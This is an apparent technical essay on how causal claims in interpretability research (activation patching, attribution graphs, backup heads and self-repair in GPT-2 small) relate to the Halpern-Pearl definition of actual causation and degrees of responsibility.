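|interaction| ≤ (change in component) × (change in bypass) × (greatest curvature)

The changes are distances between the values in the two runs, and curvature measures how far the later computation is from linear in the region between them. The interaction is therefore zero if the component or its bypass has the same value on both prompts, or if the later layers simply add the effects of the two.

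The second condition often holds in transformers that the compiler Tracr builds from hand-written programs, because Tracr keeps each program variable in its own part of the stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component or input in 99 of the 129 programs in one collection. Researchers use these compiled models to test methods for finding important components, so a method may work well on them but poorly on a trained model.

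The choice of counterfactual prompt matters a great deal in trained models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all of a model's heads by average noising effect and by average denoising effect, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
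| Indirect object, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The agreement task changes one word from singular to plural, so both the component and its bypass change very little. In the greater-than task, the model predicts the end year of an event that "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the counterfactual prompt replaces the start year with one ending in 01.

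The disagreement is clear in individual heads of GPT-2 small. The next table gives effects on the lead, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs. Each counterfactual prompt has three unrelated names. Heads are numbered by layer and then by position in the layer.

| Head | Role in the circuit | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Copies the recipient's name to the output | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
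| 9.6 | Copies the recipient's name to the output | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 5.5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| 8.6 | Steers the copying heads away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |

Head 9.9 can produce a large lead almost by itself, but removing it from a working model reduces the lead only slightly, as one would expect if something else makes up for the loss. The outputs of heads 5.5 and 8.6, by contrast, don't help in a run where the rest of the network has no repeated name to process, but removing these heads when there is a repeated name reduces the lead a lot. Ranking heads by only one kind of patching would therefore overlook some of them.

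If the counterfactual prompt only swaps the two names, head 5.5 falls from second place in the noising ranking to outside the top 26. A name still repeats in the swapped prompt, so the head's value there is presumably almost the same as in the original. In the terms of the definition, the two counterfactual prompts supply different alternative values.

### Patching many components at once

Components can also interact when a researcher patches them at the same time. In the greater-than task, replacing the output of GPT-2 small's MLP layer 1 with an average lowered the score by 0.374, and replacing that of MLP layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops. Vaidyanathan and colleagues infer that the two layers partly do the same job, so each matters more when the other's output has been replaced.

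Replacing a larger set of heads can have a smaller effect than replacing only some of them. Replacing the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit with their values on the counterfactual prompt reduced the right name's lead by an average of 4.75. Replacing all 144 heads, including those 26, reduced it by only 3.68. Replacing all the heads also had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs, so the difference wasn't an artifact of averaging.

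The 118 heads outside the circuit explain this. Replacing them while the circuit is intact lowers the lead by 1.44, so in that case they help. But if the circuit has been replaced, replacing them too raises the lead by 1.08, which means they had been pushing the model toward the wrong name.

So even if the model still predicts the right name on some prompt after a researcher patches all 144 heads, a smaller set of heads could be a cause.

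### What an average effect leaves open

A network with a fixed random seed gives one result for one prompt and one intervention. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) makes this point, but treats a published patching score as an average over a stated population of prompts and a stated population of interventions. The score is therefore a type-level claim, and changing either population changes the claim.

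*A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)*, a page in an online catalogue of methods for checking claims about model internals, gives the example of a head with an average patching score of 0.5 over 100 inputs. The head may contribute moderately to all 100, or it may be decisive on 50 and irrelevant to the rest.

An average score of 0.5 is compatible with the head being a but-for cause on none, half or all of the prompts. Suppose every prompt scores exactly 0.5, meaning that patching the head moves the lead halfway from its original value to its value on the counterfactual prompt. If the lead is 3 on the original prompts and −1 on the counterfactual ones, patching reduces it to 1, so the right name still wins and the head is never a but-for cause of its beating the wrong one. If the two leads are 1 and −3, patching reduces the lead to −1, so the wrong name wins and the head is a but-for cause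 on every prompt.

Real effects vary a lot between prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the denoising effect was larger than the size of its average for 22 of the 26 heads in the indirect object circuit. The average noising effect of head 9.9 is 0.294, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.037. That interval is narrow because it comes from 1,000 pairs, and it implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 between prompts. If the effects follow a bell curve, removing the head *increases* the lead on nearly a third of prompts.

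Calculating the same score separately for each prompt does not always solve this problem, because some scores are unreliable on single prompts. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied *faithfulness*, a common measure of how well a circuit reproduces the full model. It is a ratio whose denominator is the change in the full model's output between the counterfactual prompt and the original one. The numerator is the same change when only the circuit responds to the original prompt and everything outside it keeps its values from the counterfactual prompt.

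A perfect circuit scores 1. On one agreement prompt, a circuit with only 31 connections missed that by 0.267, and a larger circuit missed it by about 80. Wu and colleagues found that such extreme scores mostly occur when the full model's change is close to zero, which turns a small discrepancy into a huge ratio. For a single output, it's safer to report the lead before and after the patch, and whether the prediction changed.

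Even a perfect faithfulness score would not show that the circuit is a cause, because the test is large-scale denoising. It sets everything outside the circuit to counterfactual values, while the variables in a witness set must keep their actual values.

*A11* proposes a tool that would find the actual causes on each prompt and count how often each component is one. These counts would be much more informative than an average effect, but the tool doesn't exist yet. Its proposed search starts with all other components disabled and restores them until the output depends on the candidate. This follows the loose paraphrase of the definition, which makes Billy's throw a cause, so the tool could wrongly count a backup component as a cause.

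### How circuits differ between inputs

If a model handled every prompt of a task with the same components in the same way, the average would be a decent guide to each case. Several studies from 2026 tested how close models come to this, and the results depend heavily on the size of the components.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, across six tasks and five models, by taking the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. Units that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit when the units were attention heads and whole MLP layers, and 3.9% when they were single neurons.

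The high figure for large components is less reassuring because many of the shared units are MLP layers that also appear in the circuits for other tasks. MLP layer 5, for example, may be involved in nearly every output. With one of the two attribution methods, removing a different task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own circuit, and the average gap was 0.7 percentage points.

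The two attribution methods also disagreed with each other. Their component scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Both methods use shortcuts to avoid patching every component separately, so for a single output it seems wise to use their scores only to choose which components to patch.

The circuit found for a prompt also depends on the prompt's wording. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts, written from several templates, and found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each one. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. In one case, they took a circuit that favored plural verbs on one prompt and patched it on another to get the same effect, but the model favored singular verbs instead.

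*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether such differences matter to the model's behavior. It made 32 variants of four tasks, used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each, and tried each circuit on 200 prompts from other variants of the same task. Circuits often failed to transfer, and the overlap between two circuits' connections was a poor guide to whether they would. On a scale where 1 means identical connections, the median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that worked in both.

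There is evidence on the other side. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), an average of 73% of the heads of one task-related type were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples of it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Makou, Niu and colleagues go further and argue that different-looking circuits can do the same computation. They gave five Pythia models a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and has to produce "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data.

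Among the 75 extracted circuits, those for rare tokens looked different from those for common tokens. But the connections specific to one frequency range also worked in the others, and a core shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Repeating the extraction within one range also gave different circuits. The search algorithm apparently returns one of many circuits that work equally well.

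These results are compatible, because Makou and colleagues changed which tokens appeared and the other studies changed the form of the prompt. But they mean that finding different circuits for two prompts doesn't establish different causes. The circuit for one prompt may also omit components that contributed to the output, if the algorithm found other components that were enough.

### Tracing the Mary sentence by itself

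*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces indirect object prompts one at a time with a method called ACC++. The method starts from the attention heads that directly affect the right answer's logit. To explain why each head attended to a particular token, it lists the contributions from earlier components, then removes the most important ones until the attention weight falls below a threshold. It then repeats this for the earlier heads it has found. The method needs only one ordinary run of the model, because the removals affect only the calculation of that head's attention.

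Each step is close to a but-for test in which the outcome is an internal event, "this head attended to that token". Removing the selected contributions together prevents the event, but because they are chosen greedily, the set may not be minimal. As with the boulder and the hiker, a chain of such steps doesn't establish that the earliest component caused the final prediction.

In GPT-2 small, the traces separated cleanly by whether the recipient's name comes before or after the giver's in the opening clause. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by surface wording instead, such as an opening "While" or "Then". Head 9.9 appeared in both groups of GPT-2 traces but received different information in each. When the recipient comes second, several earlier heads mark that name as the second item of a pair. That cue isn't available when the recipient comes first, as Mary does, and the head receives more general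 signals about parallel structure.

A language model wrote those descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. They also acknowledge that they set the threshold by a rule of thumb and that the traces stop at MLP layers. Still, the result is a useful warning about component-level causes, because "Head 9.9 caused the prediction" could be true of two prompts on which the head was responding to different things.

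### Attribution graphs

Researchers draw an *attribution graph* for a single prompt, so it contains no averages over prompts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They first train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a separate network that imitates the model's MLP layers. It has millions of features, but only a few are active at once, and people can often say what a feature responds to. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

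For a given prompt, they then build a *local replacement model*:

1. Transcoder features take the place of the MLP layers.
2. The attention patterns and the normalization factors stay fixed at their values from the real run.
3. An error term at each layer and position makes up for whatever the transcoder got wrong.

The result gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

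Fixing the attention and normalization makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The weight of the edge from feature s to feature t is

A<sub>s→t</sub> = a<sub>s</sub> × w<sub>s→t</sub>

where a<sub>s</sub> is how active s is and w<sub>s→t</sub> is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The edges coming into t add up to its total input. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote each initial, and these feed features that promote "DAG".

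An edge weight is therefore an amount contributed in the actual run. As with the two heads that added 100 and 60 units to a logit, amounts alone don't determine whether removing something would have changed the prediction.

### What the graph leaves out

The exact match with the real output depends on the error terms. Without them, and with attention running normally, the best transcoder for an 18-layer research model gave the same most likely next token as the real model on 50% of test prompts. Those prompts excluded ones that the model got wrong or that were very easy for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still gives about 50%.

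Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of errors. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt rather than to error terms. The *completeness score* gives partial credit for inputs that the features only partly explain. Ameisen and colleagues show a graph that scores 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reports about 0.8 and 0.95 for GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion parameters.

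A high completeness score can be misleading. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a single fact in a model without changing the transcoder. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3 but the completeness score fell by only about 0.06, because error terms accounted for what the transcoder could no longer model. In an extreme case from Ameisen and colleagues, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from.

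Fixing the attention patterns also leaves them unexplained. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier word "Sally" contributed to this prediction, but not why the model attended to that word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to explain attention patterns by interactions between features and adds this information to the graphs.

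For actual causation, I think the attribution graph's most serious omission is inactive features. The graph normally shows only active features, but an output can depend on a feature being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features that lead the model to say it can't answer, so explaining why it did answer requires including features that were at zero. Preemption raises the same problem. An attribution graph of the broken bottle would have no node for "Billy's rock hits", the variable in the witness set for Suzy's throw, because Billy's rock didn't hit. Ameisen and colleagues can add inactive features by hand if they already suspect them, but have no general way to find the relevant ones among tens of millions.

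### Testing a graph on the real model

Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by changing features in the real model. In one test, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. When they reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. When they did the same for a number ending in 9, it answered 91.

These interventions come closer to the Halpern-Pearl test than ordinary patching does, because they hold other things fixed. They keep the attention patterns at their actual values throughout. Within a chosen range of layers, they also keep everything in the MLP outputs at its actual value except the contribution of the changed features. If we count these fixed quantities as variables, they form a witness set. The features for a number ending in 6 then satisfy AC2 for the outcome event "the model answered 95",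 provided we allow the reversed values. Ameisen and colleagues usually change several related features at once, so a smaller group might have been enough.

The reversed values are a problem because no prompt gives a transcoder feature a negative value. Ameisen and colleagues explain that they often have to go below zero to change the output noticeably, perhaps because their features capture only part of the mechanism. They also typically try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. Both choices increase the risk of activating a hidden pathway.

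The tests of direct edges are also easier to pass than they look. When attention is held constant, the effect of one feature on the next is a fixed linear calculation, and Ameisen and colleagues say that experiments are almost guaranteed to confirm it. The informative tests are those of indirect effects, in which changing feature A changes B, then C, and finally the output.

Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The same change made in the real model and in the local replacement model had effects one layer later that pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably from layer to layer. A graph is therefore least reliable about an early feature's effect on the final output, which is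 often what someone asking about a single prediction wants to know.

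## Backup components and self-repair

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found the likely reason why removing head 9.9 from GPT-2 small does so little damage. Three heads they called *name movers* (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) normally copy the recipient's name to the output. When the researchers disabled these heads, others in the last few layers, including eight they labeled *backup name movers*, did more of the copying.

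A year later, McGrath and colleagues found a similar effect in whole layers when a language model recalled facts. When they removed one attention layer, another compensated. They called this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads in place of severed ones. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by switching off random parts of a network during training.

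Researchers now use *self-repair* for any case in which removing a component makes later components change their behavior and restore part of the output.

### How much comes back

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text instead of a single task. An attention head's *direct effect* is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token, ignoring anything later components do with that output. If nothing else in the model changed, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

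Across a million tokens of text, Pythia-1B partly repaired the removal of many of its attention heads, and other model families did the same. But for any one head, the amount of repair varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. An average repair rate is therefore a poor guide to what happened on one prompt.

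Some of the repair comes from LayerNorm rather than from other heads or MLP layers. Before the model computes the logits, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream contributes more to the logits. Suppose a token's logit is 10, a head supplies 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the divisor by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes about 9.7, so the logit falls by about 0.3 instead of 0.5.

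Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling contributes around 30%. They describe the figure in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the repair, and they treat it only as a rough indication.

This kind of repair matters less for a yes-or-no outcome event than the percentage suggests. The final rescaling multiplies nearly all of each logit by the same factor, so it can change the size of Mary's lead over John but can hardly ever change which of them is ahead.

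### Components that stop resisting

Repair can also occur because removing a component stops later components from counteracting it. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers tend to reduce the logit of the most likely token. Rushing and Nanda traced part of this to small sets of neurons that partly erase what earlier components have written. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. These neurons differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten contributors to repair on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

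GPT-2 small also has attention heads that work against the name movers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one of them, head 10.7, in *Copy Suppression* (2023). If the token the model is about to predict appeared earlier in the text, head 10.7 reduces that token's logit. When they removed the three name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Other heads had no large negative effect in the ordinary run but began to support the right name after the removal.

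Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that letting go of resistance explains much more of what looks like backup behavior. Removing a component tests only one alternative value, so it can't distinguish a head that switches on from one that was responding in proportion all along. They therefore varied the strength of the intervention. In GPT-2 small, they moved heads 9.6 and 9.9 step by step from their values on one sentence to their values on the same sentence with the two names exchanged. Let λ be 1 at the original values, 0 halfway and −1 at the exchanged values. A later head's contribution to the right name's lead is then roughly

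E = c + γλ

where c is a constant and γ is the slope. If γ is negative, the head's contribution rises as the name movers' signal weakens. A backup that switched on only after the signal was lost would instead give a flat line followed by a rise.

Ahmad and colleagues tested ten later heads, and seven fit a straight line, all with negative slopes. The slope for head 10.7 was −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. They also tested four larger models on judging whether statements were true or false, and 52 of 81 later components had reliably negative slopes. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the repair they checked in these models.

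Their evidence for a gradual response is good, but their evidence for an exactly straight line is weaker, because they tested only on values between the ones they used for fitting. They also accept that some components may be inactive until another fails.

Whether a later head starts adding to the lead or stops subtracting from it matters little for actual causation. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the lead, a later head subtracts 70% of that, and everything else adds 0.5, for a lead of 1.4. If we remove the name mover, the later head has nothing to subtract, and "Mary" still leads by 0.5. If we also hold the later head at its recorded value of −2.1, the lead drops to −1.6. The name mover is therefore a cause with the later head in the witness set, as P was with B in the toy network. Calling the later head a backup would be misleading, though, because it would never have produced "Mary" by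 itself.

To explain why training would produce real backups, Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that the earliest one to detect the need does it and signals that it is done. If we remove that head, a later head detects the need and does the job instead. In support, they point out that GPT-2 small's backup name movers copy names in other kinds of text. However, some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

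### Finding backups by removing the primaries first

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong and colleagues looked for backup heads, assuming only that the primary components were already known. On the indirect object task, they removed heads from GPT-2 small by setting their outputs to zero and measured the average lead of the right name over the wrong one, which was 2.57 in the intact model.

| Heads removed | Separate drops, added up | Drop when removed together |
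|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone does little damage because the other is still there. Removing both does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the separate effects.

The heads' direct contributions show how the model made up the loss. In the intact model, the primaries added 2.52 to the lead, the backups added 0.57, and the other 133 heads together subtracted 0.77. Without the primaries, the backups added 1.68 and the other heads added 0.39. The 133 other heads therefore compensated slightly more than the eight that Wang and colleagues had labeled as backups. Head 10.7 is one of those 133, which fits the idea that much of the repair comes from heads subtracting less from the lead.

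To find backups, Gong and colleagues test each remaining head as follows:

1. Remove the head from the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove the primaries, then measure how much the output changes when the head goes too.
3. Subtract the first number from the second.

A backup should have a high score because it matters much more once the primaries are gone. Heads that never matter, or that are important whether or not the primaries are present, should not score highly. The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across all tokens, with each token weighted by its original probability. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no change, as it should, because the probabilities stay the same.

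The score separates the eight known backups from the other heads with a ROC-AUC of 0.941, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. The best attribution score computed from the intact model reached 0.665, and the second step without the subtraction reached 0.758.

The result also depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues searched for other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, and the score was only about 0.40 when they used those as the primaries. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports something similar in a vision model, where compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

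Two results make the 0.941 less impressive. Only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were known backups. A simpler measure, based on whether the size of a head's output rises and falls with the primaries' outputs across prompts, reached 0.93 without removing anything.

The method's advantage is also less clear outside this task. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads that continue repeated sequences and ten more picked by the method. In every model, this did more damage than removing the main heads and ten random ones. Averaged over model families, it did 6.70 times as much damage as the random choice, but removing heads picked by an ordinary gradient-based score on the intact model did 6.86 times as much.

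### Why a backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues also prove that some information about the intact model can't reveal a backup at all. Their proof is a small example. Let q be 1 if the primary route is working and 0 if we have removed it. Let b be the activity of a backup and n the activity of an irrelevant component, both of which are 1 in the intact model. The strength of the signal for the right answer is

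s = q + (1 − q)b

In the intact model, q = 1, so s = 1 whatever b is. Removing b or adjusting it slightly therefore doesn't change s. The same is true of n, which isn't in the formula. b and n also have the same activity, so any score calculated only from a component's activity, the output's sensitivity to it and the effect of removing it by itself must be the same for both.

Once we remove the primary route, q = 0 and s = b. Removing b now eliminates the signal, while removing n still has no effect on it. The proof doesn't rule out measures that compare components across prompts, which is how the simpler measure could reach 0.93.

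With values of 0 and 1, the formula has the same form as the "or" fire, because s is 1 if either q or b is 1. If q, b and n are the only variables besides s, then q and b are jointly a cause of the signal under the Halpern-Pearl definition. This makes the supposedly dormant backup part of a cause, while n is not part of one.

We can now add a variable for the backup's actual contribution, c = (1 − q)b, which is 0 in the intact model. If we set q to 0 and hold c at 0, the signal disappears, so q is a cause by itself and b is no longer part of one. Whether b is an unused backup or half of an overdetermined pair depends on whether the causal model has a variable for its contribution, just as adding B to the forest-fire model turned the lightning from part of a cause into a cause.

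### Freezing the backups

In GPT-2 small, the outputs of backup heads change when the primary heads are removed. If we treat the backup heads' outputs as variables, we can prevent this change by holding them fixed. Gong and colleagues did this by setting the three primary heads to zero, fixing eight other heads at their outputs from the intact run, and recomputing everything else.

This applies the witness-set test from AC2 to a real model. The candidate cause is the three primaries, their alternative value is zero, and the witness set is the eight frozen heads. The test corresponds to stopping Suzy's throw while keeping Billy's rock from hitting.

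| Run | Average lead |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.57 |
| Primaries removed | 2.29 |
| Primaries removed, eight known backups frozen | 1.72 |
| Primaries removed, the method's top eight heads frozen | 1.39 |

Freezing the known backups therefore caused a further drop of 0.57, and freezing the heads the method had found caused a drop of 0.90. Freezing eight random heads caused an average drop of 0.27, though this varied a lot.

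*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) defends holding variables fixed at their actual values because this keeps the imagined situation as close as possible to the actual one. For a name mover head, this means asking what it contributed with the backup heads' outputs held at what they were in the actual run.

The experiment shows that the frozen heads had been hiding part of the primaries' effect. It doesn't show that the primaries caused "Mary outscored John" on any particular prompt, because the results are averages and the right name is still ahead in every row. To apply the definition, we would need to find prompts on which the lead fell to zero or below. For each such prompt, we would also have to check whether removing just one or two of the primaries was enough, since AC3 requires a minimal set.

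AC2 also allows much larger witness sets. If we froze everything after the primaries, including the final LayerNorm divisor, the lead would fall by exactly their direct contribution of 2.52. That would leave a lead of about 0.05 on average, so the verdict could easily differ between prompts.

A witness set satisfies AC2 if changing the cause changes the output while the set is frozen, whether or not the set consists of backups. Freezing the eight heads whose activity most closely tracked that of the primaries caused a drop of 1.97, more than twice the drop from freezing the heads the method chose. Gong and colleagues don't count this as better backup detection, because removing those eight heads along with the primaries matched the effect of removing the known backups less closely.

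### Three questions about one output

Much of the confusion about backups comes from treating three different questions as one.

| Question | How to test it | Can a dormant backup be an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| What caused this output? | Change the candidate in the original run, holding other components at their recorded values where necessary | No |
| What would have caused it if the first route had failed? | Disable the first route, let the network respond, and look for causes in the new run | Yes |
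| What must we remove to stop the behavior? | Remove sets of components and let everything else respond | Yes |

Conditional co-ablation is aimed at the second question. Its second step is a graded but-for test in a model that has already lost its primaries, so a head can score high without having helped to produce the original output, as Billy's throw would.

The third question matters to someone who wants to disable a dangerous capability. Gong and colleagues warn that a researcher may appear to have removed a behavior when the network has only rerouted it. Removal can be hard even with many heads gone, since in their results GPT-2 small still got 71.4% of the prompts right without any of its 11 name movers. Unlike the first question, this one usually concerns many prompts, because removing a set of heads may stop the behavior on one prompt but not on another.

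A real backup may be an answer to all three questions, because it needn't be completely dormant. The eight backups in GPT-2 small supplied 0.57 of the lead in the intact model. If "Mary" would stay ahead on a prompt after we removed the primaries and froze everything else, some of the backups could be part of a joint cause with the primaries. Head 10.6 is closer to the textbook case, because its direct contribution was only 0.07 in the intact model and tripled to 0.21 once the primaries were gone.

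Even that example is somewhat uncertain. Ahmad and colleagues found no measurable response from head 10.6 when they exchanged the names in heads 9.6 and 9.9. They changed two primary heads instead of three, used a different replacement and measured total instead of direct effects, so the two results don't contradict each other. But whether a head counts as a backup evidently depends on how the primary heads fail.

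### Do counterfactual methods miss redundant causes?

Mueller argued in 2024 that removing components one at a time systematically misses causes. If two neurons can each push a third close to its maximum, removing either one hardly changes anything, so the search finds neither. Mueller treats backup heads and the Hydra effect as cases of preemption, where removing single components should reveal the primary component but not its backup. In practice, it may not clearly reveal even the primary, since removing all three name movers from GPT-2 small lowered the correct name's lead over the other name by only 0.28.

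According to Mueller, preemption is an easier problem than overdetermination because a researcher can remove the components they already know about and see which others start to matter, as in conditional co-ablation. With overdetermination, there may be no known component to start from, so the researcher has to search over sets of components, and there are far too many sets to try them all.

Mueller considers the objection that missing a few causes is acceptable when the search is so large. But networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the missing causes would not be a random sample and would bias the resulting picture. Another objection is that causes in a network have degrees, so a redundant component should still show a small effect. Mueller replies that researchers usually apply a cutoff to these effects, which turns them back into a yes-or-no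 list.

Mueller still supports using counterfactuals, which are easy to obtain in a network. Mueller recommends intervening on combinations of components and forcing inactive components to be active to see whether that produces the behavior. Forcing components to be active would find many backups, so it helps with the second of the three questions. It doesn't help with the first, because it would also count Billy's throw as a cause of the broken bottle.

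The philosopher Cameron Yetman gives a similar reply in defending interpretability experiments in *Representation in large language models* (2025). Yetman imagines a house that burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike. With a time machine, we could prevent only the grease fire on one trip and only the lightning strike on another. If the house burned down both times, we would learn that its destruction was overdetermined. Researchers effectively have such a time machine for a language model, because they can rerun it on the same input.

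The reply is right about reruns, but preventing one cause at a time isn't enough. The house would also burn in both reruns if the grease fire and the lightning fire had each gone out and an arsonist had burned it down. We need a third rerun that prevents both. If the house survives, at least one of them mattered. We may then need a fourth, holding some intermediate event fixed, to find out whether both fires actually reached the house or only one did. Joint interventions and witness sets provide these extra reruns. They are as possible in a network as single removals, but there are many more of them to try.

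It is less certain how often language models have truly simultaneous redundant causes. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated them in a large model, and that effects in networks usually add up, so each component makes a measurable difference. This makes redundancy less of a problem when the outcome is a number, such as the lead, than when it is yes-or-no. For example, removing either of the two heads that added 100 and 60 units, when 50 would have been enough, can lower the logit without changing the prediction.

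## Dividing responsibility among several causes

When two heads add 100 and 60 units to a logit and 50 would have been enough, each head is part of a joint cause. This verdict doesn't measure how much each head mattered, but people often want a number, especially when they need to know which of many components mattered most.

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a number based on how close the candidate came to being decisive. Their *degree of responsibility* is

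1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables we would have to change before the outcome depended on the candidate. A but-for cause has k = 0 and so a degree of 1. Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

The main example is an election with 11 voters. If Mr. B wins 6–5, any one of his voters could have reversed the result, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If he wins 11–0, a single voter makes no difference until five others have switched sides, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. The degrees add up to 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the landslide, so they aren't shares of a fixed total.

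"Responsibility" has no moral meaning here, and Chockler and Halpern remark that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Engineers can use the degree of responsibility to measure redundancy. If a program has to reach some condition at least once and reaches it three times, each occasion has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, and the program would still meet its specification if any two of them failed to occur.

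### What the formula ignores

The formula counts the variables that must change, regardless of their size. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers two people who control blocks of votes and both support the winner. If the larger block can be split, a person with one vote has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 even when the other controls 1,000 votes, because only one variable has to change to make the single vote decisive.

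A cause's degree of responsibility can also depend on how we group the variables. If we represent the 11–0 election with one variable for the first voter and one for the other ten, the first voter's degree rises from 1/6 to 1/2. Similarly, a head's degree can depend on whether a researcher treats the other heads as separate variables or combines them into one.

Chockler and Halpern suggest giving variables weights. Their example is a porch that can hold 999 pounds and collapses when one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They put each person's degree of responsibility at 1/2, but their unweighted formula gives 1, because the porch would have held either load alone. Their weighted formula divides the candidate cause's weight by the total weight of the candidate and the other variables in the contingency. It also gives each person 1, because nothing else has to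 change to make either load decisive.

Weights do help when either contribution would have been enough on its own. If we weight the two heads by what they added to the logit, their degrees of responsibility are 100/160 = 0.625 and 60/160 = 0.375.

### Responsibility under the modified version

Chockler and Halpern's formula uses the original version of the definition, so it has the same mistake about the prisoner. A loaded a gun that B never fired, yet the formula gives A's action a degree of responsibility of 1/3, because loading the gun would have been decisive if B had fired and C hadn't.

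We can adapt the formula to the modified version by using the size of the joint cause. If a cause has m members, we have to change the other m − 1 before the remaining one makes a difference, so each member has responsibility 1/m. If a candidate belongs to several causes, we use the smallest. In the 11–0 election, any six votes together are a cause, so each voter still has responsibility 1/6. A's loading of the gun has responsibility 0 because it isn't part of any cause.

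We also have to decide whether holding a variable fixed counts as a change. Chockler and Halpern count only variables that take new values. In the five-variable model of the bottle, holding BH at its actual value of 0 therefore doesn't count, so Suzy's throw has a degree of 1, as does the primary head P in the toy network. If we counted held variables too, both degrees would be 1/2.

Counting only the changes seems better for explaining what produced the output, since holding a backup at its recorded value doesn't add a second cause. But a degree of 1 then doesn't mean that the output would have been different without the component. Anyone who reports a degree of responsibility for a head should say which convention they used.

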